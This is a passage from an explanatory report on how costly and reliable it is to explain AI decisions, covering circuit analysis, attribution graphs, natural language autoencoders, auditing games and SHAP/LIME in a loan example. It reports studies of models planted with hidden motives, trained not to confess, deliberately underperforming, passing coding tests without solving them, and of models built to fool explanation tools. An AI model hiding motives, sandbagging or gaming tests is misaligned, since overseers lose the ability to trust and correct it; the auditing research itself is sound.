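The right answer scores 1, the maximum, but at this frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. Adding eight to an answer turns the hand through 112/113 of a circle, almost back to where it began, so for 100 + 50 the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network separates right from wrong answers more clearly by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer, 37, scores 5 and 45 scores only 1.4.

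This explanation passed demanding tests. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, the network's error rose sharply. When they kept only those five, the error fell by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from a formula, which raised the error by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

Nanda and colleagues did not report how many hours they spent, only that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort". Nanda announced the first results in *Interlude* a few months after leaving Anthropic, and he had spent part of that time resting, so his share of that first stage probably took a few months at most. Even one 40-hour week would be more than 100 times as long as the training run. Some details remained unclear after this work, according to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis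 of Grokking*, a later review.

That ratio compares a person's hours with a machine's minutes, and it leaves out the time people spent designing the network. It also applies only to the first explanation. Now that researchers know what to look for, 575-lab can list a new network's frequencies with a few lines of code. Someone still has to check each network, because in two of 575-lab's runs with identical settings, one network learned four frequencies and the other learned five. Larger changes can make the old explanation wrong. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same task.

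### A language model for 57 cents

GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a model of this class to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight powerful AI chips called H100s. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors, which cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026.

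In a note that Willison (2026) published, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reports training a model slightly better than the full-size GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000. At Karpathy's rate of $24 an hour, 1.43 minutes costs about 57 cents.

This is the price of one training run using a recipe that dozens of people spent nearly two years improving. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach also warns that contestants exploit quirks of this benchmark and that the contest misses effects that depend on model size.

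Explaining one ability of GPT-2 small was a research project for five people. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences that mention two people. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to name that person. The model rates the right name, here Mary, above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. The researchers tested which of its 144 attention heads were responsible. An attention head is a component that copies information from one position in the text to another. To test a head, they replaced its output with what it produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell.

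The circuit they found has 26 heads. Some detect that John appears twice and pass on the position of the repeated name. Others use this position to shift a third group's attention away from John, and the third group copies the remaining name, Mary, to the output. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name.

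But the explanation has gaps. When Wang and colleagues disabled the main heads that copy the name, other heads took over and the preference fell by only 5 per cent. A complete explanation should match the model whichever heads the researchers disable. With 26 heads there are about 67 million combinations, so they tested a selection. In the worst case, the circuit and the model differed by almost as much as the whole effect. They also skipped some checks for lack of time and did not work out what the layers of neurons between the heads contribute.

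The circuit was still good enough for the researchers to use it to find a way to fool the model. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the other name too, such as "Mary had a good day." The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The researchers admit that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

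Training a model of this class now costs 57 cents, which pays for about 40 seconds of work at $50 an hour. Wang and colleagues do not say how long their project took, but explaining this one behaviour in 2022 cost far more.

That comparison is unfair to the explainers, because their tools have also improved since 2022. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates the search for a circuit. On 17 test cases, including the name task, the program took an average of 16.3 seconds on one chip, compared with 49.1 seconds for an earlier method of similar accuracy. By Karpathy's figures, one chip costs roughly $3 an hour, so 16.3 seconds costs about 1.4 cents.

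The program outputs a list of connections, but someone still has to find out what the connected parts do. When Yin and colleagues applied their method to features in other models, their reported running times excluded the time people spent interpreting those features. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) say that research on circuits still depends on manual inspection and is mostly limited to toy tasks. One of their methods labels features directly from a model's weights, without using another AI model to describe them. It works for features that respond to particular words, but not for those that depend on context.

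AI agents could take over more of the interpretation, but it is hard to test how well they do it on famous examples. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gives a detailed description of the GPT-2 name circuit when simply asked for one, so an agent that explains this circuit correctly may be repeating published research from memory.

### Two cents a label

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, calculated that having AI models label one feature and check the label costs about $0.0235. GPT-5.2 reads 40 passages in which the feature is especially active and writes a description of it. A cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, then helps to check the description, partly by writing new sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not.

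They applied this to the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion parameters. A prompt activates 4,188 features on average, if a feature counts again each time it is active at a different word. Labelling all of them would cost

4,188 × $0.0235 = $98.42

To save money, Chen and colleagues estimate how much each feature influences the answer and label only the most influential ones. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name they recover by keeping different numbers of features. Each cost is the number of features multiplied by the price per feature.

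| Features kept | Cost of labelling them | Preference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.18 | 30% |
| 100 | $2.35 | 35% |
| 200 | $4.70 | 43% |
| 400 | $9.40 | 58% |
| 800 | $18.80 | 76% |

It costs $2.35 to label features that account for about a third of the behaviour. Reaching three-quarters costs eight times as much, and Chen and colleagues say that people find circuits of 400 or more features hard to understand. These prices are only for the labels, some of which may be poor. A researcher can still take hours to work out how the features combined to produce a single output.

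Running the prompt costs far less than labelling the features. If it takes a tenth of a second on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, a generous allowance for such a small model, the answer costs about 0.008 cents. Labelling the 100 most influential features costs about 28,000 times as much, and labelling all 4,188 costs more than a million times as much.

However, each feature needs to be labelled only once. Across 2,000 prompts, Chen and colleagues kept only about 4,400 different features. Labelling those costs $103.40, or about five cents a prompt. These prompts all involved the same task, so a lender with more varied questions would probably need more labels. The lender could also label all 524,288 features in the model's dictionary for about $12,300 and then look up any of them for free.

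Finding the influential features still took about 24 hours on one chip for the 2,000 prompts, or 43 seconds each, and every new prompt has to be processed the same way. Chen and colleagues also downloaded the second network that extracts features from Llama, so their figures don't include training it.

### What it costs to be sure

An explanation that takes little work to produce is of little use if it is false. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism, for example that some set of three attention heads carries the answer in the name task. To test a set, an experimenter runs the model on two prompts with different right answers and copies the outputs of those heads from one run into the other. The test succeeds if the model then gives a higher probability to the answer that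 belongs to the prompt the outputs came from. The claim might count as true if some set of three succeeds on more than 90 per cent of all such pairs of prompts. Nobody can try every pair, so there is always some risk of error.

They proved that any test that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, while keeping this risk within a set limit, needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. The first symbol, α, is the highest chance the tester will accept of asserting a claim that is false. D* is the amount of information that an average intervention gives, in the best possible experiment, for telling the actual mechanism apart from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. If the two mechanisms would produce almost the same results, D* is close to zero and the test takes a long time. If they would produce exactly the same results,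 D* is zero and no number of interventions can establish the claim.

Suppose α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01. The logarithm of 1/α is about 3, so the tester needs at least 3/0.01 = 300 interventions on average. D* is roughly 0.01 when the three heads succeed on 94 per cent of prompts and the claim requires more than 90 per cent. If they succeeded on only 92 per cent, D* would be about 0.0024 and the minimum would rise to about 1,260. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed to establish the claim.

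He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. They established 220 of them, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each. If an intervention took a fifth of a second on a $3-an-hour chip, the most expensive claim would have cost $7.50 to establish. They also predicted the costs from a small pilot study, and 89 per cent fell within the range they had registered in advance.

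Researchers often skip this kind of test and estimate a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts. He and colleagues checked how often this leads to a false assertion in six GPT-2-type models, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. It did so 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

Confirming a circuit takes much less computation than finding one. The search for candidate circuits and the pilot studies used about eight million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the final tests, although the researchers reused stored activations to reduce the computation in the search. Showing that no smaller circuit would work also takes more computation than showing that one circuit works, because a single set of three heads can show that three are enough, but every pair must be ruled out to show that two are not. Ruling out the pairs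 took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model.

An explanation of one network may not hold for another that performs just as well. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of the same language model that differed only in their random starting point. All ten models were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate on the name task. Two models needed only one head to carry the answer, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining model, the smallest set they found had five heads.

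Circuits can also change during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from an early stage of training to the end, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. A developer who keeps training a model after someone has explained it may therefore need a new explanation, even if accuracy has not changed.

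### The comparison at larger scale

For the clock network and GPT-2 small, the first explanation clearly cost more than a training run. This may not hold for the largest systems, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Anthropic found roughly 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and labelling that many at $0.0235 each would cost about $705,000. Labelling even a billion features would cost $23.5 million, well below the cost of developing a leading system.

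This calculation is rough, since features in a larger model may be harder to label, someone has to extract them first, and labels alone don't explain a decision. But it shows that large models are not obviously cheaper to build than to explain. They may be hard to explain because too few people and methods can put the labels together, a shortage that a larger budget would not immediately fix.

Published costs also leave out much of the labour on both sides. METR notes that the speedrun's records show only the ideas that worked, and published circuits have the same bias, because researchers rarely write up the behaviours they failed to explain. By METR's count, techniques that contestants took directly from other people's papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Counting the research behind a 57-cent training run would make building look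 much more expensive, but a fair comparison would also count the research behind the tools for explaining.

Cheaper AI lowers the cost of both building and explaining. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of labelling fell at that rate, the $98 prompt would cost less than $8 after a year. Karpathy estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 falls about 2.5-fold a year, so the cost of labelling could fall faster than the cost of training a model of fixed size. AI agents also help builders, and share credit for four of the speedrun's 77 records. Developers may spend the savings on larger models, which have more features to label.

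### A fair test

None of these studies recorded all the resources used in both building a network and explaining it. Gao and colleagues came closer by reporting computing and researchers' time for their sparse networks, but they had designed those networks to be readable.

A fair test would use new models of several sizes, so that no AI agent could have read about their circuits. The builders would record all the resources they used, including their own hours and any failed training runs. Another team would keep the same record while explaining a random sample of each model's decisions. Its explanations would have to meet a fixed standard, such as correctly predicting the effect of 95 per cent of changes to the input or to the model's internal parts before anyone ran the model with those changes.

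The people explaining the system's decisions should report the cost of the first explanation separately from the cost of, say, the hundredth, by which time their tools already exist. If the hundredth explanation kept taking a larger share of the training cost as models grew, even after several years of better tools, that would be good evidence that explaining really is more expensive than building. If the share shrank with each generation of tools, the researchers who blame today's tools for the gap would have the better case.

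## How far researchers can trace an output to its causes

A test like this would need a way to explain single outputs of large models. The most detailed method so far is the attribution graph, which shows how the features behind one output influenced each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the version Anthropic published in March 2025.

### Building an attribution graph

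Researchers first train a second network to imitate a language model's layers of neurons, leaving the attention layers between them unchanged. Like a sparse autoencoder, the second network learns to use only a few features at once, which tends to produce features that people can label. The network trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of a smaller test model with a substitute, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts. So for each prompt they study, researchers add a correction at every layer, equal to the substitute's error there. They also keep the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, fixed at the original model's values. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original's output on that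 prompt, though not necessarily by the same mechanism. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

Next, a program links the active features. With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

If a Texas feature has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Austin" feature's input. The total input is the sum of all such contributions, including those from the error nodes, just as the lender's score is the sum of its points.

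The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of links, so the program removes the nodes and links that have little effect on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, and researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

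### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

The graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin. On the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital city. These and the Texas features together promoted "Austin". The shorter route linked Dallas directly to Austin, without going through the Texas features.

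Experiments on the original model supported the longer route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the features that promote naming a capital were suppressed, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. To change the answer to Sacramento, the researchers swapped in California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

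The evidence for the Texas step is strong partly because Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They took the features they manipulated from the substitute model, but the original model produced the word "Sacramento". Still, saying that the model worked out the state first is an incomplete explanation, because the shortcut also contributed. The graph also doesn't explain why the attention layers carried information about Dallas to the end of the sentence, since the method takes attention patterns as given.

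### What has improved since 2025

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those examples captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic added that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words.

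Human work has fallen most. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a cheap language model label the features and sort them into groups. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. On 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, the program found a group for the middle step in 97. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

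However, Patel and colleagues studied a model with only about two billion parameters. On arithmetic, the program's labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism. The program also ignores the links between features when it groups them.

Patel and colleagues chose a kind of question that researchers already knew how to trace, so their 97 per cent is not an update of Anthropic's figure of a quarter. They also made graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had another model pick ten for people to examine. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed the name of a river that the text had not yet mentioned.

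Researchers have also reduced their dependence on the substitute. *ADAG* (2026) automates the description of graphs built from a model's own neurons. These graphs avoid the errors a substitute makes in imitating the model, but they rely on the neurons being interpretable, as Cammarata argues they are. Researchers had already used such graphs to find much the same route from city to state to capital in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. This makes it less likely that the route in Haiku was an artefact of the substitute.

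Another Anthropic tool can handle much longer texts, up to around ten thousand tokens, but it describes what a model represents at a given point and does not trace how one step led to the next.

### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced this tool. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short passages of English about them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and uses it to approximate the activations. Training adjusts both copies to make the approximation as close as possible to the original activations, so nobody needs to know the correct description in advance.

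The researchers score the result as follows:

score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error from always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models, including the large Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require readable English, and untrained copies of a model wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point, which helped keep its text readable.

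To test whether the verbaliser's text had anything to do with the model's behaviour, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit before that line had begun. The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activations at the end of the first line. The model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time. Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

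The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have pushed the model towards that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it in its background instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and added the resulting difference, odd answers became much more common.

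Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think it shows less, because adding the difference may work like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The model would then respond to the new information whether or not the original text had described its state correctly. The experiment was also fragile and did not appear to replicate on the publicly available version of Opus 4.6.

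### How a false text can score well

Suppose a verbaliser writes "the user lives in Ohio" whenever the activations represent Texas, and the reconstructor has learned to turn that sentence back into the Texas activations. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the text would be false. Šekrst and Geld mainly argue that a sentence can identify a state without describing it, and that the training score only rewards identifying it.

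Such a blatant swap is unlikely, because both copies start from ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But "the user lives in Ohio" means the same thing in French, so this check would miss a false statement that the verbaliser used consistently.

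The texts contain many false statements. One about the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

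These checks used statements about the prompt, which anyone can compare with the prompt. An investigator usually wants to know about the model's reasoning, and there is nothing to compare statements about that with. The researchers could test such statements only indirectly. For example, when they made test prompts more realistic, the texts were less likely to mention being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might represent only that a prompt looks artificial, which would produce the same pattern even if the model had no belief about being tested.

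More training does not necessarily make the texts more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly level during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased, and proposed a training score that limits the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded true statements about the prompt and penalised false ones. This made the texts considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague.

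Bazzani and Mossing also showed that the score can improve while the text becomes less useful. They had an open model answer maths problems without writing out any working, and checked whether the text named a plausible method. It did so less often later in training than early on, although the rebuilding kept improving.

### Finding planted flaws

Nobody knows the true reasons for most of a model's behaviour, so researchers also test their tools on models with a deliberately planted flaw. In an auditing game, the auditors have to find the flaw without being told what it is.

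Anthropic's 2025 game used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. The researchers trained Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the motive. It also cites another 2025 game, in which seeing only the models' answers was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

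AI agents have since replaced the human teams, which lets researchers repeat a game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the first such version, in which tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data were key to success. An outside investigator may not have the training data, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game without it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an autoencoder found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

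Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could talk to each model and then make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, at least one of which had to be right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time by conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many different openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent without examining the target's internal workings.

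Internal tools helped less, though this test did not include natural language autoencoders. On the models that were easiest to audit, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained most thoroughly against confessing, the investigator did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than by conversation alone. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the investigator missed it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A tool showed features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding.

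Success also depends on the type of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found that auditors detected racial bias most often and age bias least often. Auditors without access to the models' internals did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, where internal tools were least needed.

An auditor can also report a flaw that does not exist. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave a blind auditor transcripts from an ordinary Llama model with no planted flaw. When the model was told not to deny having goals, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8 per cent of attempts that nothing was hidden. With two other sets of instructions, the auditor was right about half the time.

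Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden flaw. An auditor finds the flaw in six of them but also reports a flaw in 45 of the 90 sound models. Only six of the 51 reports are correct, so a report alone would be poor evidence against any particular model.

### What an expert could say under oath

Suppose a lender asks a leading language model whether to approve a loan, the model recommends rejecting it, and a court asks an expert why. The expert's strongest evidence would come from changing the application and running the model again.

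Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, an open model, Gemma-3-27B, misread a short piece of code that produced a random number, stating the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When an AI investigator renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The misleading names had therefore caused most of the errors. A full investigation, with five to 15 such experiments, cost about one to two dollars.

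If the model refused the loan application in 26 of 30 runs with a missed payment included and in one of 30 with it removed, the expert could estimate how likely it is that the missed payment made the difference to this particular refusal. At most about one in 26 of the refusals would have happened without it, so the chance that it made the difference is at least 96 per cent. With so few runs, sampling error could lower that minimum to about 75 per cent, but a few hundred runs would give a more precise figure. An expert who had tried 15 changes before finding one that worked should test that one again on fresh runs.

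This would let the expert say with confidence that the missed payment was a cause of the refusal, but not that it was the only cause or how it led to the refusal. The expert would also need the same version of the model, with the same settings and background instructions.

Reading the model's activations would be a poor substitute for these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The texts produced by the autoencoders usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered behaviour.

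An expert could sometimes testify about the mechanism behind an output with moderate confidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a case in which Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. An expert could therefore testify that the earlier calculation probably produced the reported answer. That conclusion would be stronger if altering the relevant features changed the answer.

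The same expert should not testify that Opus 4.6 intended to deceive anyone. The texts mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to mislead. An autoencoder text with no other support is a reason to investigate, and Anthropic tries to corroborate such findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

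Only people with access to a model's internals could give this evidence. Outsiders can use autoencoders on some open models through the website Neuronpedia. Lin and Chanin (2026) of Neuronpedia warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the texts these tools produce can be wrong, and they ask for reliable tests that are hard to game. If a model's parameters are secret, an independent expert would need the developer's cooperation to examine its internals.

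No expert could swear that they had a complete account of why a leading model refused a loan, or that the model had no hidden motive. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method would very likely miss important computation, so finding nothing wrong was only weak evidence that a model was safe. The auditing games of 2026 give little reason for more confidence, since most of the agents looking for a motive planted in Haiku did not find it.

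## Whether the explanations that systems supply are true

Few refused loan applicants will have an expert investigate their case. Most will get a few lines that software produced in seconds, such as a list of the inputs that counted most against them or a statement of what would have changed the result. If the lender consulted a chatbot, its staff can ask the chatbot why. If these quick explanations are true, explaining a decision may be much easier than the research on mechanisms suggests.

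### Dividing a score between two inputs

Lists of inputs usually come from feature attribution methods. Many of these use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In a loan decision, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and another person's.

Suppose the lender tries a model with only two inputs. It multiplies income, in units of £10,000, by five minus the number of missed payments, and approves scores of 15 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed two payments scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the lender refuses. Ruth, who earns £50,000 and has missed one payment, scores 5 × 4 = 20 and gets a loan. The refused applicant wants to know how much of the 11-point difference is due to her income.

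That depends on which input we change first. If we start with Ruth and lower her income to £30,000, her score falls by eight points, from 20 to 12. Adding a second missed payment then takes off another three. In the opposite order, the missed payment takes off five points and the lower income takes off six. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over all the possible orders:

income: −(8 + 6) / 2 = −7

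missed payments: −(3 + 5) / 2 = −4

The two values add up to −11, the whole difference, and income looks like the main reason for the refusal. But Omar also scored 20, with an income of £40,000 and no missed payments, and when the applicant is compared with him, missed payments look like the main reason instead.

| Compared with | Changing income first | Changing missed payments first | Value for income | Value for missed payments |
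|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (£50,000, one missed) | −8, then −3 | −5, then −6 | −7 | −4 |
| Omar (£40,000, none missed) | −5, then −6 | −8, then −3 | −4 | −7 |

The applicant and the model are the same in both rows. If we average the two comparisons, the inputs tie at −5.5 each.

SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values, makes the same kind of comparison. It treats some of the inputs as missing and fills them in with values from a comparison group (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*). A lender that chooses the group therefore has some influence over which reason ranks first. Both rows of the table are faithful to the model, because every number comes from running it. A refusal letter becomes misleading when it gives low income as the main reason but leaves out the words "compared with Ruth".

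### Methods that disagree

LIME, another popular method, doesn't use a comparison person. It generates many artificial applicants who differ slightly from the real one, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Near the refused applicant, an extra £10,000 of income adds three points and an extra missed payment subtracts three, so LIME would give the two inputs equal weight. This would differ from both rows of the table, but none of the three explanations would be wrong, because LIME estimates the effect of small changes, while Shapley values divide up the difference in score between the applicant and another person.

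Such disagreements are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a case where a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan according to one method and against refusing it according to another.

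Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model. One of their measures was the share of top inputs that two explanations had in common, so two lists of five inputs that shared three would score 60 per cent. The methods often disagreed. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

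*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give more similar explanations of them. This would spare a lender from sending two conflicting letters, but two methods that agree can still both be misleading. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is harsher. It cites earlier research in which a tiny change to the input greatly changed the explanation while the prediction stayed the same, and it calls an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases worse than none. It also objects that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation disputes only an approximation of the model. This criticism is fair to LIME's weighted sum but less fair to the exact calculation for Ruth and Omar, which approximates nothing. With many inputs, however, SHAP usually has to estimate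 the values.

### Innocent reasons for a biased decision

A dishonest lender could exploit these methods. Slack and colleagues built models that decided purely by race or, for a set of German loan records, purely by sex, and designed them so that LIME and SHAP would give innocent reasons for the decisions. They report that the standard versions of the two programs did not identify race or sex as important for anyone in the test data.

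Both programs test a model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble any real person, so an explanation can accurately describe what the model does with those cases and still be wrong about how the model treats real people. Comparing real decisions, as Peter Norvig suggested, would have exposed these models immediately, because everyone of one race got one result and everyone else got the other.

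The experiment by Slack and colleagues means that a regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination should not accept an explanation from these programs as proof of innocence. It does not suggest that ordinary lenders' explanations hide racial bias, because the researchers set out to deceive the programs.

### The same attribution for opposite models

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that an applicant who learns that her income counted in her favour cannot conclude that earning more would help further, though she will probably assume so. The theorem covers every attribution method, including Shapley values, that meets two conditions. The contributions must add up to the whole difference between the applicant's result and the comparison's, and if a lender adds two models together, the attributions for the combined model must be the sum of the attributions for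 each.

Suppose two models score applicants on income alone. Both give 5 points to an applicant on £30,000 and 3 points to a comparison person on £20,000. The contributions in an attribution must add up to the whole difference, so income gets +2 in both models. But a £1,000 pay rise would raise the applicant's score to 5.2 under the first model and lower it to 4.8 under the second. If she has only the attribution, she can only guess whether a pay rise would help her.

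The theorem proves that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common among trained models. Such cases are not far-fetched, since in the lender's eleven-parameter network an extra year in the job helped one applicant and hurt another. The simple remedy in this case is to run the model with an income of £31,000, which answers the applicant's question directly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of a model's inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are closely correlated, as income and rent are. One model might rely more on income and another, equally accurate, more on rent. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and rent first for the other. A stable ranking would be the same for both, and a complete ranking could not call the two inputs tied. The core of the proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked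 it using the proof language Lean.

If a lender retrains its model every year, the main reason in its refusal letters could change from income to rent even though the new model is no more accurate and the applicants are much the same. Each letter could still be true of the model that made the decision. The lender could avoid this problem by reporting that income and rent are too closely related to say which mattered more.

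### Showing that a decision was wrong

Many people want an explanation so that they can dispute the decision. Suppose an explanation shows that an applicant who was refused a loan would have been more likely to get one if she had asked for a larger amount. That sounds absurd, but *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that it falls well short of proving that the refusal was a mistake, though the applicant may think it does.

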